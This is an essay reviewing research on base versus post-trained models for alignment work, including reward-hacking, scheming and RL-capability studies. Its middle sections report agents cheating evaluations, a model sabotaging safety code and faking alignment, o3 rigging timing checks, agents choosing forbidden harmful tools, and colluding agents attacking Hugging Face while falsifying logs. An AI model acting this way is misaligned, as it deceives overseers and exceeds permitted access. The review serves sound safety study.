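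Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, though this was a single early trial.

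The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

This is much stronger evidence of useful work than anything from Loom, but the task suits agents. Anthropic chose it because it has a single objective measure of progress, which most alignment problems lack. The study also doesn't show how well a person steering a base model would have done.

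One result partly supports the argument for variety. When all the agents started from the same prompt, they quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. This lack of variety held the tuned model back, but giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point was enough to make a large difference.

### A checkpoint from the middle of training

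Conceptual work can't be scored automatically. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which makes agents good at mathematics and code, may make them worse at conceptual work. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores better however small p is. But in philosophy, the right response is often that nobody knows or that the question is confused.

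The evidence is indirect. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Both are tuned reasoning models that may differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that an earlier checkpoint of either would be better at philosophy. Other evidence suggests that post-training narrows a model's output, but most of it measures wording, which can become more uniform without the output containing fewer ideas.

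The essay also gives counterarguments. Research also requires sustaining a long argument and checking its steps, and the suspect training probably improves both. Different prompts or more samples recover some of the lost variety. It may make sense to have one model propose ideas and another criticize them. Even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning may have learned from reasoning written by models that had undergone it.

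The essay's writer knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on this kind of work, and suggests starting with open model families that have base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Forecasting questions whose answers are now known would be easy to score. For philosophy, trained philosophers could grade the reasoning in each model's best attempt out of many, and check whether it notices the trap in a question such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent. (He didn't.)

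## The case for studying trained agents in alignment research

Base models appeal to people who want a safe research assistant because these models haven't been trained to get results. For researchers who study dangerous behaviour, that can be a reason to use other models. If the failures that matter come from training a model to succeed at tasks, a base model can't show them, however well a researcher prompts it.

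Some failures also appear only after a long series of actions. An agent has to meet an obstacle, give up on the honest approach, find another and persist with it. A base model will often have stopped or lost track of the task by then.

### How a rare trick becomes a habit

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring, without doing what the designer wanted. A very simple kind of reinforcement learning shows how training can spread it. The developer samples many attempts, keeps the ones that pass the test and trains the model to imitate them. After each round,

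new odds of using the trick = old odds × (pass rate with the trick / pass rate without it).

Suppose 1% of attempts use a trick that passes 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. The trick's share rises to about 8% after one round of training, 45% after two and 88% after three. Real training is more complicated, and developers try to find and close such loopholes. But someone who tested the starting model would have seen the trick in only 1% of attempts and might well have ignored it.

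### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat makes a model worse in other ways. They started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the model could cheat on them.

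The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its answers involved reasoning about how to look aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks.

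This is the best evidence for studying trained agents, because the researchers knew what the model was like before training and controlled what changed. It also shows why a chat test isn't enough. But the team deliberately gave the model exploitable tasks and taught it how to exploit them, so the 12% rate is a poor guide to how often a released model would sabotage anything.

Reinforcement learning can also make the tests less reliable. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of evaluation awareness (a model treating its situation as a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested. An agent may therefore behave well late in training partly because it has noticed the test. Both figures come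 from that run, so they can't show how a base model would compare.

### Cheating by finished agents

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behavior in released models that such training may have caused. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timing check so that the program appeared to run almost instantly.

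An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, and in about 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. This may be because RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring program, but its tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolds. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

o3 appears to have understood that its cheating was not what the user wanted. After it had planned one of these cheats, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have recognized that the scenario was invented. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who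 had tried its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores.

METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, because it cheated in METR's tests even though nothing in them rewarded it for its score. That is plausible, but METR did not test o3's base model. The amount of cheating that reinforcement learning produces also varies. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five tuned models in four scenarios. o3 cheated by far the most, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

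### Agents under pressure

METR found that some agents cheated to get a better score. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do something harmful to finish a job. It gave each agent a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions warned against using one of the tools and explained the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, and messages put the agent under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money.

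The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI copying or spreading itself). Running each one under six kinds of pressure makes 5,874 tests. All the dangerous tools are simulated, so an agent can choose one without the skill to build a weapon, and the benchmark can measure propensity separately from capability.

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases, the highest rate among the models. o3, which cheated the most in METR's tests, had the lowest rate. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name sounded dangerous and 59.3% of the time when it sounded harmless, even with the same description and warnings. Sehwag and colleagues think this suggests that the model's safety training responds more to alarming words than to consequences.

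These results support testing agents over many steps, since a single question would miss the effect of mounting pressure. They are much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes this effect, because the main comparisons are all between tuned models. Running the benchmark on a base model would not easily settle the question, since the model might use the forbidden tool only because it predicts that a character whose safe tool keeps failing would do so.

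### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious known case of agents doing something nobody asked them to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible.

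About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the hidden text without doing the exercise. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, so they set out to fool it. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text.

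The agents knew the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help one another. At least one refused. An excerpt in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* shows the agent that refused calling another agent's uploads malicious.

It would be hard to see any of this in a base model. Many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long, and the attack grew out of days of failed attempts. A base model could perhaps write a convincing message from the middle of the conspiracy, but that wouldn't show that it would have reached that point by itself.

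The incident fits, though imperfectly, the idea that training for success produces agents that pursue a score beyond what their instructions allow. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI redacted some of the background on how it trained that model. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

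### Why base models rarely cheat

If reinforcement learning creates the tendency to cheat, base models should cheat less. The only large count of cheating by base models comes from Qin and colleagues, who ran six of them as agents on SWE-bench Verified. The software bugs in this benchmark have public fixes, so an agent with internet access could look up the answer. The team searched the commands in 24,000 runs for attempts to use the network.

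Only 144 runs (0.60%) contained such an attempt, and in 17 (0.07%) the model seemed to be looking for a solution. The two models worst at fixing bugs, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base, accounted for 111 of the 144 runs and 14 of the 17.

That pattern makes a simple lack of skill an unlikely explanation, because trying to open a web page takes one command and the weakest models tried most often. A subtler lack of skill is still possible. To cheat on purpose, an agent has to notice that it is failing, realise that a fix probably exists elsewhere and decide to look for it. Base models often don't follow up after a failed test, so many of them may never have reached the point where they would consider cheating.

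The set-up also encouraged honest work. Every run began with steps in which the tuned model investigated the bug honestly, which made honest continuations more likely. The agents could not see the scoring program, and METR suspects that seeing it prompted much of o3's cheating. The audit looked for only one kind of cheating, so it would have missed an agent that rigged a test on its own machine.

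The team did not run the same audit on tuned models. The 0.07% is not comparable with o3's 30% on RE-Bench, because the tasks, the opportunities to cheat and the definitions of cheating all differ. The team only wanted to know whether cheating had inflated the base models' scores, and found that it could have added at most 0.23 percentage points to any of them.

The low rate is therefore weak evidence that base models have little disposition to cheat when their prompt shows somebody working honestly. But it gives little reassurance that cheating will stay rare during training. With the pass rates in the earlier example, a trick used in 0.07% of attempts at the start would be used in more than 80% after four rounds of training.

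### Plans written in words

People who want to study agents have also argued that agents are easier to understand than the models inside them. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this case for "language agents", in which a program stores an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and calls a language model to update them. One example is a simulated town whose residents each have a written life story and make a new plan every day. A researcher can find out what a resident wants by reading the stored text.

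Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would also solve an old problem with rewards. Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick over. A language agent's owner can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model that understands English won't treat turning the brick over as stacking it. Using illustrative numbers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered their estimate of the chance that people lose control of a human-level AI, with catastrophic results, from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions.

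Others with a similar view added that agents built from steps people can follow would not need such powerful models. Some expected these agents to become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

The evidence from o3 and ExploitGym goes against the point about rewards. The agents understood their clear written instructions and cheated anyway. The argument assumed that an agent that understood its goal would pursue it. That assumption is less safe once developers train the model on whole tasks, because the reward then shapes how the agent responds to its instructions.

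Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubted that a model could secretly pursue its own aims through an agent, partly because nobody tells the model that its output controls the agent. That is no longer true of models that developers train inside scaffolds, though it is closer to true of a base model continuing what looks like an old log.

The point about readability has held up better. An early worry was that a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models sometimes justified an answer without mentioning a hint that had swayed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they could not reproduce this with GPT-4. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a better answer. It found that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor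 to detect that the model had used the clue. A model can hide the influence of a simple hint more easily than it can hide a complicated plan, and complicated plans are more dangerous.

The Hugging Face agents were similarly open about their plans. At least 20% of them showed an interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the record shows a different command from the one the agent ran. All the falsifications METR found were small trials. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer reading their transcripts might have seen it too, so in this case their stated thoughts were a better guide to what they did than the log was.

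This openness may not last. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't alter their reasoning, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. METR's 2025 report warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. The danger seems real, since OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag unnoticed when testers pushed it to do so.

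There were also too many Hugging Face transcripts for anyone to read them all, so METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a harmful code change under an innocent description, and Sol failed to make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. Written plans make an agent easier to study than a bare network, but researchers still need to be able to trust whoever or whatever reads those plans.

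### What the training added

Defenders of base models can accept nearly all of this and still argue that studying a trained agent alone doesn't show what its training did. Calculating how training affected a rare trick requires knowing how often the model used it before training, and METR's tests of the finished o3 don't measure that.

Anthropic's experiment is persuasive largely because it began from a pretrained model, and one of its results suggests that pretraining influenced the misalignment. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways. Rewarding it for forbidden cheating then made it more like such a person, while rewarding it for permitted cheating didn't. On this view,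 reinforcement learning triggered the wider misalignment through associations the model had learned in pretraining.

Changing a model's training documents may not be enough to break that link. *Shallow Beliefs (2026)* reports an attempt that used about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. This is a reason for caution about results like those of Tice and colleagues, who changed a model's answers with documents about well-behaved AI but did not use reinforcement learning. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the newer one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model.

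METR now wants outside investigators to examine the causes of such incidents as well as the events themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask, among other things, whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. They would need checkpoints from before and after each run to find out. The checkpoint just before a suspect run would usually be a better comparison than the base model.

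The base model could still help with the narrower question of how training contributes to an agent's cheating. Investigators could take an agent's log, cut it off just before the first decision to cheat, and measure the probability that each checkpoint assigns to that step. If the base model assigns it about the same probability as the trained agent does, training mainly made the agent persistent enough to get that far. If the base model assigns it a much lower probability, training probably changed the choice itself.

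## Does post-training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Training can change the choice an agent makes, or it can keep the agent going until it reaches that choice. Researchers have a similar disagreement about skills, over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Much of the dispute over testing base models depends on whether post-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones. If it only brings out existing ones, a developer can find them early by sampling many attempts from the base model and checking whether any succeed. If every attempt fails, the developer has good reason to think the final agent will lack the ability too. But if post-training adds abilities, those failures are little evidence of what the final agent will be able to do.

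Researchers usually compare curves of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training. They call the result sharpening if pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, and expansion if pass@k at large k rises too.

### Where the curves cross

The argument took its present form with a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with hundreds of attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports that with up to 1,024 attempts, there were few problems that only the trained model solved (0% to 1%). The problems came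 from AIME 2024, a contest for strong American school students, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
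| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The 96% is the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts when each has a 5% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). After training, this model solves four fewer problems within 64 attempts, but it is far more useful to anyone who gets only one try. A researcher who stopped at eight attempts would conclude that training had added abilities, while one who continued to 64 would conclude that it had removed some.

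The training method helps explain how a model can lose the ability to solve a problem. A common method draws a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 66% of groups of eight contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps making the model more likely to use whatever works on those.

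### What lies behind the new successes

If training only sharpens existing abilities, a base model should be able to solve the problems that its trained version seems to have learned to solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics. The model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its pass@1 was 23.5%, its pass@4 was 60% and its pass@16 was 91%.

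This is less surprising than it sounds, because the problems had been counted as wrong based on a single attempt in which the model always took its most probable token. A model with a success rate of 23.5% usually fails a single attempt. The sample is also small. If a tenth of such problems were out of the base model's reach, a sample of 29 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. These are also school problems, so the result provides little evidence about hard ones.

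Some apparent gains in skill from post-training are improvements in formatting. For most of their other analyses, Du and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already been tuned, and graded its answers in two ways. The strict grade required the right answer in the required format, while the lenient grade ignored the format. Brief reinforcement learning mostly improved the strict grade. It also strengthened features (directions in the model's activations) connected with line breaks, arithmetic symbols and the start of a new step.

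The team then added those features to the model from before this training, much as the refusal researchers had added a refusal direction. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, and the share of answers in the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Adding the features changed lenient accuracy much less. Lenient accuracy did rise, from 30.0% to 40.8%, when the team restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues therefore think long training can add a modest amount of real reasoning skill.

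Yang made a much larger comparison, of 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. Each model made eight attempts at every physics or mathematics problem, under a limit on the number of tokens. The analysis divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from giving an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the change from being right more often among finished answers.
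- Reach is the score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that gap closed when the starting models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. On problems where the trained models had pulled ahead at 4,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 44% to 80%, compared with the trained models' 68% at the 4,000 limit. On the problems picked at 8,000 tokens, they rose from 38% to 59%, compared with the trained models' 65%. A comparison at a tight limit can therefore make it look as if training added knowledge that the starting model already had but ran out of tokens to use.

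Sixteen of the 20 models were trained under limits that their starting models rarely hit. Reliability on physics rose in all sixteen, but reach increased by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

Even that small figure may be too high. At first, 144 physics problems appeared solvable only by the trained model. In the larger of two batches, the starting model solved 87 of the 121 problems with 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer separated the models when Yang generated the answers again, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 were real differences in physics. The smaller batch had two more real differences, making five in 144, or 3.5%. A test with eight attempts can be expected to produce many apparent differences that don't hold up, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of cases.

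However, none of the 20 starting models is a base model. Their developers had already trained them to reason at length, in some cases on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. If that earlier training added abilities, Yang's comparison starts too late to detect them. The study is good evidence that another round of reinforcement learning adds few new solutions to a model that already reasons well, but it doesn't estimate how much post-training as a whole adds to a base model.

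### A few decisions per solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning it first. Its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 19.32%.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers had the two models write solutions together. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models' most probable choices differed, in which case the researchers used the trained model's choice. The choices differed at only about 4% of tokens, yet the mixed solutions were nearly as good as the trained model's own.

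| Who writes the solution | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The first word, "Alright", recovered about a third of the gain by itself. The trained model opens its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem", and a base model that continues from "Alright" is presumably more likely to produce the careful, long-winded reasoning that follows such an opening. Zhang and colleagues cite research that links these openings to the training data, so the base model was probably trained on reasoning of this kind.

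Later choices mattered more than the opening. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 reached only 14.74%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either. The trained model seems to have learned how to continue at particular points in a solution, and the base model could generate most of the text in between.

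This fits both sides of the dispute. The base model wrote 96% of the text, including nearly all of the algebra, so most of the competence was there before post-training. But the other 4% is about 250 tokens in a typical mixed solution, and a base model sampling by itself has to get enough of those tokens right in a single attempt to reach the answer.

The result also shows that "sharpening" is a loose description. If training only made the base model's most probable solutions more probable, a sampling method that favours those solutions should give the same improvement without training. Zhang and colleagues tried one such method, power sampling, which raised pass@1 on the easier MATH-500 problems by two to four points in three base models but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

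With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that training removed some useful variety from the model's output. However, the mixed method uses the trained model at every token, so 67.5% is not a base-model score, and a tester who had only the base model could not use the method.

Lucky guesses can also inflate scores at such large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem. Real models don't guess evenly, but a model with more varied answers will get more lucky hits. To find out whether a model can solve a problem, a tester has to read the successful attempts as well as count them.

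### Starting reinforcement learning earlier

The best evidence for expansion in a true base model comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved during the run. For a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially.

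When Bansal and colleagues trained a checkpoint on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, they saw the more familiar pattern. The worked solutions raised pass@32 a lot, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while raising pass@1. They conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens only when it comes after instruction tuning, because the model has already been trained on good solutions and has less left to learn.

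That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' main mathematics experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The number of attempts may matter more. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes overtook the trained models only when the number of attempts reached the hundreds, so a trained model that leads at 32 attempts could still fall behind at 500.

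The experiment has other limits. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints never improved, and the figures for those checkpoints include only runs that did. The base checkpoints also got eight solved examples in their prompts while the trained models got none, so the base curve partly depends on how well those examples worked. Although the checkpoints are base models, their pretraining text was unusually rich in mathematics and included FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers.

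Another of the team's results helps explain when training can add abilities. When they trained checkpoints on about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one, pass@8 and pass@32 rose above what reinforcement learning achieved. A model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only what it produces, whereas solutions written by someone else can contain steps it would hardly ever try. Developers often take such solutions from a stronger model, so training on them is probably the easiest way to add abilities that the base model lacked.

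In the other, they added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Reinforcement learning on MATH then gave a much larger improvement. Making the model four times bigger raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but hardly changed the size of the improvement. The gain from reinforcement learning seems to have depended heavily on the pretraining data.

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success to reinforce, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% do. In a small experiment on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, Yang tried to get round this shortage of successes by supplying the physical set-up of problems that the model almost never solved. This brought no clear benefit on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model can also learn to solve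 a hard problem by practising on easier ones, if the skills carry over.

### Agents that search

Agents might be different, because repeated attempts don't help if none of them can include a necessary step. For example, an agent that can't name a film's director without searching needs one search to find the name and another to find the director's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help.

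Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of tool use. Their agent had a single search tool and ten paragraphs to search for each question. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by imitation of expert trajectories, using the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version answered at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching where the tool was available:

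| Kind of question | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two searches, in any order | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@1, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained agent pulled ahead at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

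The numbers are too small to support much confidence in that. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. The 64 failures also don't support the paper's claim that a question was unsolvable at any number of attempts, because an agent with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row more often than not. The comparison between the two kinds of training is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search questions that imitation didn't and missed only one that imitation solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

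The starting model was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, although the paper calls it the base. The paper's account of the mechanism sounds more like bringing out abilities than adding them. Both versions stopped benefiting after two rounds of searching. According to Zhai and colleagues, training shifted probability towards whichever of the agent's existing strategies more often led to a correct answer.

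*KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, reports a larger effect. One of its KARL family of document-search agents was trained to write reports from biomedical papers. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best report out of two scored higher on average than its starting model's best out of sixteen. The paper describes this as solving problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in sixteen. But a report gets partial credit for each expected point it covers, so the average could rise because most reports became more complete, even if no problem became newly solvable.

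A second KARL agent gives more direct evidence. It had to find the one person or thing that met several conditions, and each answer was either right or wrong. The trained agent correctly answered, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed all sixteen times. Databricks had left all such questions out of the training, so the agent must have learned something from other questions that carried over. Luck probably accounts for part of the 37.2%, since a model with a 3% chance of answering a question correctly would still fail all sixteen attempts 61% of the time. Running the starting model another sixteen times on these questions would show how much was luck.

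Databricks also tested where this agent's improvement came from. On long searches, the history becomes too long for the model to read, so the model has to summarise its progress and carry on from the summary. The team let one model do the searching and another write the summaries:

| Searches | Writes the summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 0.44 |
| Trained model | Starting model | 0.46 |
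| Starting model | Trained model | 0.54 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from better summaries. The starting model already searched almost as well as the trained one, but it lost track of what it had found. A mathematics problem that fits in one response would not reveal this weakness, which may be one reason why studies of agents and studies of mathematics seem to reach different conclusions.

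KARL's starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, was apparently a tuned release, since Databricks lists it among existing agentic models and could run it as a search agent before training it further. So neither agent study compares a trained agent with a true base model. They show that reinforcement learning can still raise a tuned agent's score at 16 or 64 attempts, which makes it risky to assume that the mathematics results apply to agents. The gain over a true base model could be larger, because it would include the effect of instruction tuning, or smaller with many attempts, because a base model's attempts are more varied.

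### Thirty steps in a row

Small improvements in reliability can look like a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which have to go right, and a base model gets each step right 70% of the time. One attempt succeeds with probability

0.7³⁰ ≈ 0.00002,

or about twice in 100,000 attempts. Sampling 64 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to only 0.14%, and the tester would need about 31,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one. Now suppose that post-training raises the success rate on each step to 97%. One attempt then succeeds with probability

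0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The model has gained no new ability at any step, but it is now about 1.4 times as likely to get each step right, which makes it almost 18,000 times as likely to finish the task.

By contrast, if a model solves a short mathematics problem in 5% of attempts, a tester who samples 64 attempts has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. This is why sampling works so well in the experiments on school problems, and why their results can't simply be extended to an agent doing a day's work.

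In real tasks, steps vary in difficulty and affect one another, and an agent can sometimes repair a mistake. If the base model in this example noticed and fixed half of its failed steps, its success rate per step would be 85%. One attempt would then succeed 0.8% of the time, and 64 attempts would contain a success 39% of the time. Learning to recover from errors could therefore give a tester a realistic chance of seeing a success, even if the model got no better at the steps themselves. Unnoticed mistakes make success less likely, because later steps build on them.

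So a base model may already have the abilities an agent needs for each step, and post-training may still let the agent complete whole tasks that nobody could have got the base model to complete. Yang's results on reliability and Zhang and colleagues' 4% of tokens are consistent with this, and so are KARL's summaries, since one poor summary can spoil a long search.

A claim that an ability is "already present" is also incomplete without a number of attempts. Ordinary sampling gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually produce any solution that can be written down. What a tester can find in practice depends on the number of attempts and on how early the tester can detect a failure. If the tester could check each step of the 30-step task and let the base model try it up to three times, each step would succeed 97.3% of the time and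 the whole task 44% of the time, slightly more often than the trained agent succeeds in a single attempt. Without these checks and retries, the base model would almost certainly fail the whole task 64 times in a row.

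## Can today's base models act as agents?

Base models can complete some agent tasks from start to finish. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that six open base models solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model and the scaffold. A base model might be expected to fail nearly every time when a task needs thirty good steps in a row, and largely the same team had taken a similar view a year earlier. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) called it "not feasible" to run base models on full agent tasks, and turned the tasks into multiple-choice and short completion questions instead.

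Each run could last up to 30 steps, but the base models did not need to get every step right, because software tasks usually let an agent recover from a bad one.

### A log for the model to continue

The team's method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), has the base model continue a log of somebody's work on the task, without changing the model's weights. Each entry begins with a Markdown heading, followed by free-form reasoning, a shell command between a pair of XML tags, and the command's output between another pair. The model writes the next reasoning and command, then stops at the closing tag so that the scaffold can run the command.

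For each task, the team took the first three steps of the log from a run by a tuned model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). In these steps, the tuned model might list the repository's files or open a few that looked relevant. All six base models got the same opening for a given task. The team checked that the opening did not give away the fix, and stopped at three steps because longer openings sometimes contained part of the fix.

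ASAP gives a one-time hint when a model submits before editing a file or repeats a command. The hints are general, such as a suggestion to try a different approach. If the model does the same thing again, the run ends.

The team ran every model eight times on each task, and the table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Terminal-Bench tasks are carried out at a command line, and BrowseComp-Plus tasks are research questions that need repeated searching.

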